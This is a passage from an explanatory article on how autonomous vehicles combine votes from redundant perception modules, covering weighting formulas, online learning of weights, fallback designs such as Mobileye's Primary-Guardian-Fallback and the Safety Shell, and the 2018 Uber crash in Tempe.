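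| 17 of 20 right | 1.73 | 0.35 | 1.50 |
| 19 of 20 right | 2.94 | 0.45 | 2.30 |
| 20 of 20 right | infinite | 0.50 | 3.04 |
| 200 of 200 right | infinite | 0.50 | 5.30 |

The first three rows match the accuracies of the example car's map, camera and fusion modules. When each module has only 20 test cases, both cautious formulas let the camera and map modules outvote the fusion module, so the car uses a majority vote and avoids the large loss in fog.

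No weighting formula is best for every set of accuracies. The Bayesian weights are optimal if the designers' prior beliefs are right and the modules err independently. In simulations with five experts whose accuracies were drawn at random, the Bayesian weights were the most accurate of the three at every sample size. The plain log-odds weights became more accurate than the k/m − ½ weights at about 60 test cases per expert. In another simulation, with accuracies chosen to favour log-odds weights as much as possible, this happened at about 13 cases.

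Weighting each module by k/m − ½ cannot make full use of one excellent module. Suppose one module is almost perfect and two others are right slightly more than 75% of the time. The two weaker modules can together outvote the excellent one, so the vote is right only about 94% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that the loss is never larger than the roughly 6 percentage points in this example.

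Sixty cases are far too few to settle which rule the example car should use. Even if the designers knew the camera and map modules' accuracies exactly, they would need about 6,000 cases to distinguish a fusion module that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 94.4% of the time. An error that small hardly matters under test conditions, but it determines whether the car has any protection when the fusion module gets worse.

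### What is stable and what is not

In *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) compare the accuracy designers expect, calculated from their estimates, with the accuracy the vote achieves when its weights are based on those estimates. They also compare both with the accuracy it would achieve if the weights were based on the true values.

If the estimates are right on average and the modules are independent, the expected and actual accuracies are equal on average. With fixed weights, the vote's accuracy changes in proportion to each module's accuracy, so deviations upwards and downwards cancel out. The loss compared with weights based on the true values is at most

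(1 − A) / 2 × Σ dᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

where A is the expected accuracy of the vote, pᵢ is the estimate for module i, and dᵢ is the furthest the true value can be from it in either direction. If each of the example car's three accuracies is within 2 percentage points of its estimate, the average loss is at most 1.5 points.

Despite these results, the loss can still be large in one condition. Suppose 2% of driving is in fog. The fusion module and the car are then both right 94.5% of the time overall, as the car's designers expected. A car that switched to a majority vote in fog would be right 94.8% of the time. Not switching therefore loses only 0.3 points on average, but 16.5 points in fog. The formula for the maximum loss doesn't apply here because it assumes a range that extends equally far above and below the estimate. A module at 94.5% can't improve by more than 5.5 points, so the formula can't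 cover a fall to 70%.

Changes in the modules' accuracy also have to be independent of one another. If fog makes all the modules worse at once, as in an earlier example, a majority vote can be wrong about twice as often as the designers expect, even if they know each module's overall accuracy exactly.

Bai and colleagues also show that accuracy changes in steps as the estimate for a module changes, because most small changes in a weight leave every decision the same. In the example car, only three rules are possible if the estimates for the camera and map modules are correct:

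| Estimated accuracy of fusion | Resulting rule | Car is right if fusion's true accuracy is 95% | Car is right if it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 65.4% | Follow the camera | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 65.4% to 94.4% | Majority | 94.6% | 86.5% |
| Above 94.4% | Follow fusion | 95.0% | 70.0% |

In fog, estimating 60% instead of the true 70% lowers the car's accuracy by 1.5 points, while estimating 95% lowers it by 16.5. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a numerical example with four sources, and they advise underestimating a module when in doubt. They did not prove that this holds in general, and they leave open what happens when estimates are systematically too high or too low. Their advice is also based on total errors. If misses are much worse than false alarms, underestimating the only module that can detect a hazard may be more dangerous than overestimating it.

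### Weights from tests in other conditions

A larger test set does not help if it covers the wrong conditions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are real. The score fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. The clear scenes came from a different dataset, so differences other than weather may have affected these figures.

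A weighted vote depends on which module is better, and that also changed with the conditions. In clear weather, the small detector YOLOv8n scored 0.60 and Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design, scored 0.56. In rain, snow and darkness, Faster R-CNN scored slightly higher. Designers who set the weights from the clear-weather scores would favour the weaker detector in three of the four other conditions.

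A single accuracy figure for each condition can also hide differences between types of object. At night, the YOLO11m detector's score fell by 22% for cars, 35% for people and 91% for lorries. The lorry figure is very uncertain because the night images contained only 22 lorries.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the same problem with a confidence threshold. Their detector reports an object only if its confidence exceeds the threshold, and they wanted it to miss at most 20% of objects. It missed 25.1% in fog when they used one threshold for all weather, and 28% to 36% at night when they used a threshold set on clear days.

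Setting a separate threshold for each condition then brought the misses back under 20%. This led to between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 at night, which is too many for any car to act on. A new threshold therefore can't replace information that the camera doesn't have, and neither can new weights.

Separate settings also require the car to know the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from the camera images, but their estimators did not reliably identify fog. A car could use other evidence, such as its fog lights or a weather service, but if it got the weather wrong, it would use the wrong weights for every module at once.

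### Weights from reported confidence

A soft vote partly avoids this problem because a module's confidence can drop when its input is less informative. This works only if the confidence stays calibrated in the new conditions.

Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. The three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. Faster R-CNN's error was 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. The error of DETR, a transformer-based detector, was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. Designers who average a YOLO detector's confidence with DETR's are therefore combining numbers that mean different things, especially at night.

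The YOLO result is encouraging, but calibration error covers only the objects that a detector reports. A missed object has no box or confidence score, so it does not affect the calibration error. At night, YOLO11m's average precision more than halved while its calibration error stayed low. The important number for a vote on braking is the probability that a hazard is present when the module reports nothing, which calibration error does not measure.

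Engineers can correct a network's confidence after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) argue that such corrections fail in unfamiliar conditions because they treat every input alike. For each possible object, their method estimates how common similar internal descriptions were among the detector's correct detections in training, then adjusts the constant accordingly. On a camera detector and a lidar detector, this gave better calibration than the standard corrections in both familiar and changed conditions.

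*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) changes the training instead. On two sets of small images, its method had lower calibration error than most others at every level of distortion. Such methods reduce the problem but don't guarantee that an output of 0.05 means a 5% chance in a kind of fog that nobody tested. A limit on confidence is still useful because one extreme value can outweigh two sound ones, as in the earlier example with three probabilities.

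### Weights from the situation

A module's weight can also depend on how good its view is. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Laimona and colleagues, 2025) applies this to several vehicles that share what they see at a pedestrian crossing. The method ranks each vehicle by how much of the crossing it can see and by how large the pedestrian appears in its camera image, which depends on distance. A vehicle changes its judgement if all the higher-ranked vehicles disagree with it.

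In one example with five vehicles, three report a pedestrian and two report an empty crossing. The two that miss the pedestrian are the lowest-ranked, and both correct their reports if they take input from two better-placed vehicles. The ranking is incomplete, though, because one vehicle sees more of the crossing, another sees the pedestrian at a larger size, and neither is better overall.

In a simulation with 20 vehicles or robots, following the best-placed one introduced 3% new errors, following two that agreed introduced 2%, and a majority vote introduced 50%. This is weak evidence for the ranking, because Saidi and colleagues generated the errors on the assumption that better-placed systems make fewer of them, which guaranteed that the ranking would work. The simulated systems were also wrong 52.7% of the time on average, and a majority vote among systems that are worse than chance will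 usually be wrong.

The method is also difficult to use in practice, because a real car has no distance measurement for an obstacle it has missed. One vehicle in the example has a score for the pedestrian's apparent size although it did not report a pedestrian, so the calculation presumably used the pedestrian's true position.

Weights based on distance and angle also don't account for weather. *RAF* (2026) found that adding a camera to a detector based on lidar and radar helped in normal weather but helped little or not at all in bad weather, and sometimes made the results worse. Weather affects some parts of the image more than others, so a close camera with a good angle may still be unable to see the spot that matters.

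### Weights from experts and language models

Before testing, expert judgement may be the only source of weights. The Bayesian formula works well with such opinions because test results gradually replace them. Suppose experts think the camera module is right 85% of the time, and the designers count this opinion as 20 test cases. Then α is 17, β is 3 and the weight is 1.73. If the module is then right in only 70 of 100 foggy test cases, the weight falls to ln(87 / 33) = 0.97, close to the 0.85 that the test alone would give.

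GPT-4o proposed weights of 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419 to Gao and colleagues. Log-odds weights for the same three classifiers, scaled to sum to 1, would be 0.26, 0.35 and 0.39. These are closer to GPT-4o's weights than to those from the failure analysis.

GPT-4o may not have done the calculation. Gao and colleagues tried several versions of the request and published the best results, which makes the method look better than it would from a single attempt. A designer who already has the error counts can put them into a formula that anyone can check. Without those counts, neither the designer nor a language model has a measurement of how this particular camera performs in fog.

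### Learning new weights during use

A machine can also adjust its weights as it works. The simplest method is to ignore every module that has ever been wrong and take the majority of the rest. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that if one of K modules is perfect, this method makes at most log₂K mistakes. The method has no modules left to vote once every module has made a mistake, which would happen within minutes in a car.

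Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, from 1989, reduces a module's weight instead of removing the module. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) gives the steps:

1. Add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the larger total.
2. Find out the correct answer.
3. Multiply the weight of every module that was wrong by a fixed number between 0 and 1, such as ½.

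Here are six moments in fog, starting from the example car's old weights. In each moment exactly one module is wrong.

| Moment | Wrong module | Weight behind the right answer | Weight behind the wrong answer | Car | New weights (fusion, camera, map) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fusion | 2.83 | 2.94 | Wrong | 1.47, 1.73, 1.10 |
| 2 | Fusion | 2.83 | 1.47 | Right | 0.74, 1.73, 1.10 |
| 3 | Map | 2.47 | 1.10 | Right | 0.74, 1.73, 0.55 |
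| 4 | Camera | 1.29 | 1.73 | Wrong | 0.74, 0.87, 0.55 |
| 5 | Fusion | 1.42 | 0.74 | Right | 0.37, 0.87, 0.55 |
| 6 | Map | 1.24 | 0.55 | Right | 0.37, 0.87, 0.28 |

The car would have made three mistakes here with the old weights and none with a plain majority vote. With the algorithm, it makes two. The algorithm does better than the old weights because it stops following the fusion module after one error, but it also overreacts. After the third moment, the camera module outweighs the other two combined, so when it next makes an error, the car does too.

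The algorithm comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about independence. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) gives the proof for halving. Whenever the car is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, and that part is halved. The total therefore falls to at most three-quarters of its previous value. After M mistakes by the car, it is at most W × (¾)ᴹ, where W is the starting total. A module that started with weight w and made m mistakes still has w × (½)ᵐ, which cannot be more than the total. Taking logarithms gives

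M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂(W / w))

For the camera module in this run, m = 1 and W / w = 3.3, so the car can make at most six mistakes. In a run of six moments, the car could be wrong every time and still be within that limit. Over 1,000 moments in fog, a camera module that is right 85% of the time makes about 150 mistakes, so the guarantee limits the car to about 365. A milder penalty brings the factor of 2.41 closer to 2. According to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), the best penalty depends on how many mistakes the best module will make, which nobody knows in advance.

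The guarantee is relative to the car's best single module, and in a long run the algorithm ends up following that module. After 1,000 moments in fog, the fusion module has made about 150 more mistakes than the camera module, so the algorithm has halved its weight about 150 more times. The car is then right 85% of the time, slightly less than the 86.5% of a majority vote. When the fog lifts, the fusion module makes only 10 fewer mistakes per 100 moments than the camera module, so it needs about 1,500 clear moments to catch up. A lower limit on each weight would shorten the delay.

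*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) presents two methods that look for the best group of experts instead of the best single expert. The first gives every expert on a committee an equal vote, learns how accurate each one is, and removes experts as long as this makes the committee more accurate. Liu and Etesami prove that the best such committee always consists of the most accurate experts, so the method only has to decide how many to keep. In the example car, it would keep only the fusion module in clear weather and all three modules in fog. The second method learns unequal weights. They tested both methods on groups of language models, with an outside judge or a person scoring each model's answer after every question.

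### Why a car rarely gets the feedback it needs

All these methods need the correct answer soon after each vote, which a car sometimes gets. If it brakes and the road turns out to be empty, every module that voted for braking was wrong. An obstacle that is unclear at 80 metres may be obvious at 20, and the car can then score its modules' earlier votes. Abramowitz and Mattei suggest something similar for machines with two kinds of sensor, where slow but reliable sensors check the fast ones at regular intervals.

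A miss is harder to learn from because, as Taylor and colleagues note, it leaves no trace while the detector is running. If no module notices a ladder at the edge of the lane and the car passes it, the car records four seconds of correct driving. A collision may reveal a miss, but by then it is too late for an update to help.

Hazards are also too rare for one car to learn the weights in a single patch of fog. If hazards occur in 1 of every 1,000 moments and 2% of driving is in fog, a car meets one hazard in fog per 50,000 moments. Collecting 60 of them, about as many as log-odds weights needed in Berend and Kontorovich's simulation, would take three million moments, or more than 800 hours of driving at one moment per second. A fleet could collect them much faster, but the learning would no longer happen within one car in one patch of fog.

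Hazards are rare, so almost all the feedback comes from clear roads, and this can reward the wrong module. A broken module that always reports a clear road is right in 999 of 1,000 moments. A camera module that raises false alarms on 15% of clear roads is wrong in about 150. The weighted majority algorithm would soon give nearly all the weight to the broken module, and the car would no longer brake. Designers can prevent this by scoring hazards and clear roads separately, but the score for hazards would then rarely change.

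### Scoring modules by agreement

If the correct answer is unavailable, a machine can score each module by how often it agrees with the others. Abramowitz and Mattei cite earlier work that uses agreement with the majority as a stand-in for competence. But if only the fusion module can detect a fallen ladder, the machine marks it wrong and the other two right each time it correctly reports one. If each marked error halves a module's weight, two such cases reduce the fusion module's weight from 2.94 to 0.74, so the other modules outvote it by a larger margin the next time.

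Scoring modules against the weighted result is no safer. In the example car, that result always matches the fusion module's vote, so the fusion module would get a perfect score even in fog. The camera and map modules would lose weight whenever they voted differently, even if they were right.

Abramowitz and Mattei work out what happens with a separate judge who is sometimes wrong. If the judge is right with probability j and a module with probability p, they agree with probability

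jp + (1 − j)(1 − p)

A judge who is right 60% of the time rates a module that is right 90% of the time at 58%, and one that is right 60% of the time at 52%. The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 6. This can be useful because it keeps the best module from deciding alone. In an example with five experts, the judge would have to be right more than 96.2% of the time to give the best expert full control. These ratings assume that the judge's errors are independent of the modules' errors, which isn't true when the judge is a majority vote that includes those modules.

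A cleverer method uses how often each pair of modules agrees. Ai and colleagues fit the accuracies that best explain these rates. For three modules and a yes-or-no question, the calculation is short. Let a₁₂ be the share of cases in which modules 1 and 2 agree, and let s₁₂ = 2a₁₂ − 1. If errors are independent and each module is equally accurate on hazards and clear roads,

(2p₁ − 1)² = s₁₂ × s₁₃ / s₂₃

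In fog, the fusion module agrees with the camera in 64% of cases and with the map in 60%, while the camera and map agree in 67.5%. The formula gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.28 × 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.16, so the fusion module's accuracy, p₁, is 70%. The car can therefore detect that the module has become less accurate without any data on whether an obstacle was present. It needs many separate scenes to do this, because 100 scenes leave an uncertainty of about 5 percentage points in each agreement rate.

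The method fails if modules share errors, because shared errors make the modules agree more often, which raises the estimated accuracy of both. In the earlier example where the fusion module repeated a quarter of the camera's errors in clear weather, the two agree in 87.5% of cases. The formula then puts the fusion module's accuracy at 99.1% instead of 95%, which gives it a weight of 4.7 instead of the best weight, 2.65.

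Weighting the votes of language models can make the result more or less accurate than a plain majority vote. In simulations with six independent judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that weights learned from votes alone beat a plain majority when the judges differed in quality. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the Dawid-Skene method (1979), which also learns weights from votes alone, on real models with correlated errors. On one language test, the method was less accurate than a plain majority. On three others, the best single judge beat every way of combining the votes, including methods that had access to the correct answers.

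Shin and Sala (2026) argue in *VoirDire* that it is impossible to tell from votes alone whether judges agree because they are right or because they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. They therefore deliberately change superficial features of the answers and give less weight to judges whose scores change. This raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points over existing methods. Engineers could do something similar with recorded drives, for example by adding artificial fog to a scene with a known obstacle and checking which modules stop reporting the obstacle. They would then have correct answers for rare hazards without waiting for those hazards to occur, though only for the kinds of fog they can imitate.

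## What should the system do when its modules disagree?

When modules disagree, a weighted total still gives an answer, but designers can also make the machine

- act only if every module calls for action
- act if any one module calls for it
- abstain, which means making no decision yet and waiting for more evidence
- enter a safe state, such as slowing to a stop
- ask a person

A car that hasn't decided whether to brake keeps moving, so waiting has the same effect as driving on until the decision comes.

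### One, two or three alarms

Suppose each of three modules misses 10% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 2% of clear moments, and their errors are independent. If braking takes two alarms, the formula for three redundant circuits gives a miss rate of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. If one alarm is enough, the car misses a hazard only when all three modules miss it, which happens in 0.1³ = 0.1% of cases. If braking takes three alarms, a single miss prevents it, so the car misses 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of hazards. The same formulas give the false alarm rates. The last two columns of the table assume that 1 in 1,000 moments contains a hazard.

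| Rule for braking | Hazards missed | False alarms, as a share of clear moments | Missed hazards per million moments | False alarms per million moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module alone | 10% | 2% | 100 | 19,980 |
| One of three | 0.1% | 5.9% | 1 | 58,749 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.12% | 28 | 1,183 |
| Three of three | 27.1% | 0.0008% | 271 | 8 |

Only the two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single module. Because these modules are equally good, a weighted vote with a threshold of half the total weight gives the same rule. By the cost-based threshold, it is the best of the three rules if a miss is between about 5 and 2,100 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, one alarm should be enough to brake, although with one decision per second, the car would brake unnecessarily about every 17 seconds.

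"Unanimity" can mean either of two extreme rules. If all the modules must agree before the car brakes, it misses 27% of hazards, but if they must all agree before it drives on, a single alarm stops it. A specification that requires unanimity is therefore incomplete unless it includes which action the modules must agree on.

### Waiting for more evidence

A vote that decides only when all three modules agree is rarely wrong. With the same modules, it wrongly reports a clear road for 0.1% of hazards and wrongly reports a hazard in 0.0008% of clear moments. But it gives no answer for 27% of hazards and 5.9% of clear moments. Braking whenever there is no answer gives the same result as the one-of-three rule, and driving on gives the same result as the three-of-three rule.

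Abstaining when modules disagree helps a self-driving car only if the car can do something else in the meantime, such as slow gently, or if better evidence will arrive soon. Another frame from the same camera blinded by glare adds little. Getting closer to the obstacle adds more, but leaves less distance to stop. At 30 metres a second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 56 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 80 metres ahead, the car can wait at most 0.8 seconds before braking.

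### When stopping is dangerous

When the modules disagree, the system can't always slow to a stop safely. An aeroplane in flight can't stop, and *The Safety Shell* points out that stopping in a motorway lane is generally not safe enough, and neither is stopping on a railway crossing.

Pulling over first is better, but it requires the car to detect whether the lane beside it is free. If fog or a dirty sensor caused the disagreement, the modules may disagree about that lane too. Designers therefore have to check that the car can still reach its safe state with whatever information remains.

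Frequent stops are also a problem, so it is better to respond to most disagreements with a milder first step, such as leaving a larger gap to the car in front.

### When a person can't respond in time

A person can help if the machine stays safe long enough for them to understand the problem and act. On Lufthansa Flight 1829, the right explanation came about 48 minutes after the dive began, which was soon enough because the pilots could hold the aircraft level. The example car has 0.8 seconds, which is too short for a driver who is not already watching the road to look up, understand the problem and brake.

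*DriveMCP* (Nadiri, Cina and Rad, 2026) describes a driving assistant with separate modules for perception, traffic rules, weather and the condition of the car. A final check uses safe distances and the time to a collision to decide whether the assistant advises the driver or intervenes. If the assistant can't read a speed-limit sign with confidence, it advises the driver to slow down and looks up which limit applies.

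In simulation, its advice took less than a second. That is fast enough for a speed limit, but a driver with an obstacle 80 metres ahead has no time to hear the advice and react.

### Can support cancel an objection?

In a weighted total, strong support from some modules can make up for a serious objection from another. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a paper from the Spanish bank Santander, compares this kind of rule with three others that give objections more power.

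Six language-model modules, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, judged six proposed protocols for keeping a group of computers in agreement when some of them send false messages. Each module had its own speciality, such as correctness of proofs, simplicity or efficiency. Every module scored each protocol from 0 to 1, based on a fixed questionnaire, and either accepted or vetoed it.

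| Rule | Proposals accepted, out of six |
|---|---|
| Any module can veto | 0 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |
| First negotiated protocol | 2 |
| Second negotiated protocol | 3 |

The average gave all six modules equal weight. If five modules score a proposal at 0.72 and the sixth scores it at 0, the average is 0.6 and the proposal passes. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz argue that this kind of combined score hides structured disagreement, because enough support can offset any concern. A veto preserves every objection, but in their experiment it blocked every proposal.

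The modules designed the first negotiated protocol themselves, after the veto rule had rejected all six proposals. It works like this:

1. Reject a proposal if another one scores at least as high with every module and higher with at least one.
2. Reject it if any module scores it too far below that module's favourite.
3. Hold a limited number of rounds in which the amount of support needed gradually falls.
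4. Accept a proposal with enough support only if no module still has an unresolved, concrete technical objection.

For the second protocol, the modules kept these steps and changed settings such as the limit in step 2. Five of the six modules approved the change, and one more proposal then passed.

The study doesn't show which rule is best. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz acknowledge that they ran each rule once and counted only how many proposals it accepted, without assessing whether it should have accepted them. They also told the modules to design a protocol that accepted more than the veto rule did, so the rise from zero to two accepted proposals is partly a result of the instructions.

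The vetoes may even have been mistakes. All six proposals had supposedly passed a check of their formal proofs before the modules evaluated them, yet the modules that specialised in proofs flagged some as incomplete or badly structured. Either some of these objections were unfounded or the earlier check was too lenient. If the objections were unfounded, using the average score despite them may have given the right result.

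If the modules all judge the same fact, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, each answer is evidence about that fact, and support from the others can outweigh one module's objection. If each module checks a separate condition and all the conditions have to be met, adding up their votes makes no sense. A camera module's high confidence that the road is clear doesn't make up for a brake failure reported by another module. Similarly, if the speed limit is 80 km/h and a weather module puts the highest safe speed at 50 km/h, the average of 65 km/h is too fast.

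The negotiated protocols are also impractical for a local decision. A car has no time for several rounds of discussion, and it cannot reject every option because it has to do something.

### When there are no votes to count

A majority needs at least two modules to give the same answer. That is easy when the answers are "brake" and "don't brake", but three modules estimating a lane's position will almost always give three slightly different answers. A voter can take the median of single numbers, such as distances, but this doesn't work for complete plans.

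Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the lane and three modules propose these plans:

| Plan | Sideways position at the obstacle | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 3 metres left | 15 m/s |
| Pass on the right | 3 metres right | 15 m/s |
| Stop in the lane | Centre | 0 m/s |
| Median of the three | Centre | 15 m/s |

Each module's plan avoids the obstacle, but the median plan drives straight into it at 54 km/h. The position and speed in a plan depend on each other, and taking the median of each separately can combine the position from one plan with the speed from another.

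### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposes a rule called Primary-Guardian-Fallback that never needs two matching answers. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, the company's presentation to investors, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use this rule for outputs such as lane positions and a majority vote for a braking decision with three sensors.

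The Primary and the Fallback separately predict where the lane is. The Guardian checks whether the Primary's prediction is valid. If it is, the car uses that prediction. Otherwise, it uses the Fallback's.

The car can end up with a wrong lane in only three ways:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its lane, so the Primary and the Guardian have both failed.
- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian rejects its lane, but the Fallback is wrong too, so the Primary and the Fallback have both failed.
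- The Primary is right but the Guardian rejects its lane, and the Fallback is wrong, so the Guardian and the Fallback have both failed.

Every failure therefore needs two faulty parts. If the parts fail independently, each with probability at most e, any given pair fails together with probability at most e². There are three pairs, so the probability of a wrong lane stays below 3e². If all three parts fail with probability e, the exact probability is 3e² − 2e³, the same as for a two-of-three majority.

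The rule works well even if the Fallback is much simpler than the Primary. If the Fallback is wrong in 5% of cases and the other two parts are each wrong in one of 1,000, the car gets a wrong lane about 101 times in a million, about a tenth as often as with the Primary alone. The Guardian only has to check that one lane is usable, not that two lanes match, so small differences between the Primary and the Fallback don't matter.

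As with voting, shared faults can remove most of the benefit. Suppose engineers trained the Primary and the Guardian on the same recordings, and both treat an old, half-erased road marking as the edge of the lane. The Guardian then accepts the wrong lane, and the car never uses the Fallback's correct one. If each part fails once in 1,000 cases and the Guardian shares a tenth of the Primary's failures, the car gets a wrong lane about 102 times in a million instead of 3. The two-of-three vote has a similar failure rate when a tenth of its failures are shared. In the worst case, where every fault affects exactly two of the three parts, the car gets a wrong lane 1,500 times in a million, compared with 1,000 for the Primary alone.

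Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz present the rule as a theorem, without a proof, and say that it assumes independent failures. They are Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, and the same slides argue for Mobileye's approach over those of Waymo and Tesla. The slides give no measured failure rates for the three parts. A separate company post, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), sets the goal that a self-driving system should go at least as long between failures as human drivers do. A car maker would need to measure how often the parts fail together to know whether the rule helps meet that goal.

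Other designs also check a proposal before using it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) adds such a check to a system that chooses among possible behaviours. If a command fails the check, the system moves down through layers of fallbacks. The paper demonstrates this in a Pac-Man simulation. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which is used on the road, also has a fallback design.

### Switching to another plan

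*The Safety Shell* still treats one alarm as enough to signal danger, but avoids stopping the car for every alarm. It uses two or more channels, each a complete driving system with its own picture of the surroundings and its own planner. The system checks every channel's plan against every channel's picture and treats a plan as dangerous if any picture shows too high a risk.

The system then calculates how long the car can follow its current plan before only emergency braking would avoid the danger. If there is enough time, the car continues, which gives the channels time to correct themselves. If time runs short, the car switches to another channel with a safe plan. It brakes hard only when no channel offers a safe plan and the remaining time falls to a set limit, which was 0.4 seconds in the published tests.

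In one simulated case, the preferred channel places a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second places the same person close to it and about to cross. With 1.6 seconds left, the car keeps its plan. A tenth of a second later the channels still disagree, so the car switches to the second channel's plan and continues without emergency braking.

The researchers simulated driving at speeds of 29 to 90 km/h and inserted faults into the channels. The table compares the Safety Shell with four other designs. In the "merged free space" design, the planner uses only areas that both perception systems report as free.

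| Design | Main system misses an object: crashes | Journeys finished | Two systems miss the same object: crashes | Journeys finished | Second system reports a pedestrian who isn't there: journeys finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single system | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | Not tested |
| Monitor with emergency stop | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Merged free space | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
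| Three perception systems, one planner | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When the second system reported a pedestrian who wasn't there, the designs that failed to finish braked at 8 m/s², close to the limit of a car's brakes. The Safety Shell braked at 0.2 m/s². On these tests, the simpler merged design did as well as the two-channel Safety Shell. The Safety Shell did better when the main planner made a dangerous plan, because it could switch to another planner, whereas the merged design had to stop.

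In another test, one channel missed a pedestrian and the other missed a car in the next lane. All the designs with more than one perception system avoided a crash because they treated both reported objects as real. A rule that required both channels to confirm each object would have ignored the pedestrian and the car.

The simulation is weak evidence about real crash rates because, apart from the inserted faults, every channel had perfect data on its surroundings and correct predictions of movement up to three seconds ahead. When two channels shared a fault, the third avoided crashes because the researchers had not given it that fault. They say they know of no way to measure how much the unknown weaknesses of different channels overlap. Unnecessary alarms could also be more common in real traffic, where three imperfect channels would check one another's plans many times a second.

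### A voter with a fallback that uses no AI

*Connected Dependability Cage* deals with harmless disagreements by comparing only objects that are close enough to matter. The car calculates a zone around itself from its speed, steering angle and braking distance. A majority of the AI models must confirm an object in that zone before the car adds it to its picture of the surroundings. The voter excludes models whose results differ too much from the others.

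A second monitor looks for scenes unlike those in the training data, because the AI models may all be wrong about them. If it finds one, the car switches to a system that uses no AI. This fallback groups neighbouring lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as boxes for cars and cylinders for pedestrians. If the car can't resolve the problem, a person in a control centre can change its settings, stop it or drive it remotely.

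The researchers tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. To test the voting part, they stuck a poster of a car on a box and placed the box in the ID.3's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model detected only scattered points and did not classify them. When the box entered the zone, the disagreement triggered an emergency stop.

With only two models, there was no majority to follow, so the test showed that the system can detect a disagreement but not that it can resolve one. The stop was also reasonable because there was a box in the road.

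In the other test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and triggered an emergency stop. The researchers then retrained the model on the recording, and it recognised the person when they repeated the scene. This is weak evidence that the model would recognise people lying in other positions or places.

The researchers did not report miss or false-alarm rates. They also did not test the switch to the non-AI fallback, which matters most if all the AI models make the same mistake.

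### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point with no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

The car's system combined data from lidar, radar and cameras. When the sensors gave different results, it used a priority scheme that favoured certain sensors and more recent detections, rather than a vote. The crash is therefore an example of a system handling inconsistent judgements badly, not of a vote going wrong.

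The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It could have stopped from that speed in about 30 metres. But it kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
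| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an emergency, but the system holds back braking |
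| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sounds; the system plans to slow gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions would have shown that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Without them, the system treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

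A vote on the classification would not have solved this. "Pedestrian" was not among the possible labels, and the system would still have lost her earlier positions if the winning label kept changing. Detecting that something was crossing the road was enough for the car to avoid her, even if the sensors classified her differently.

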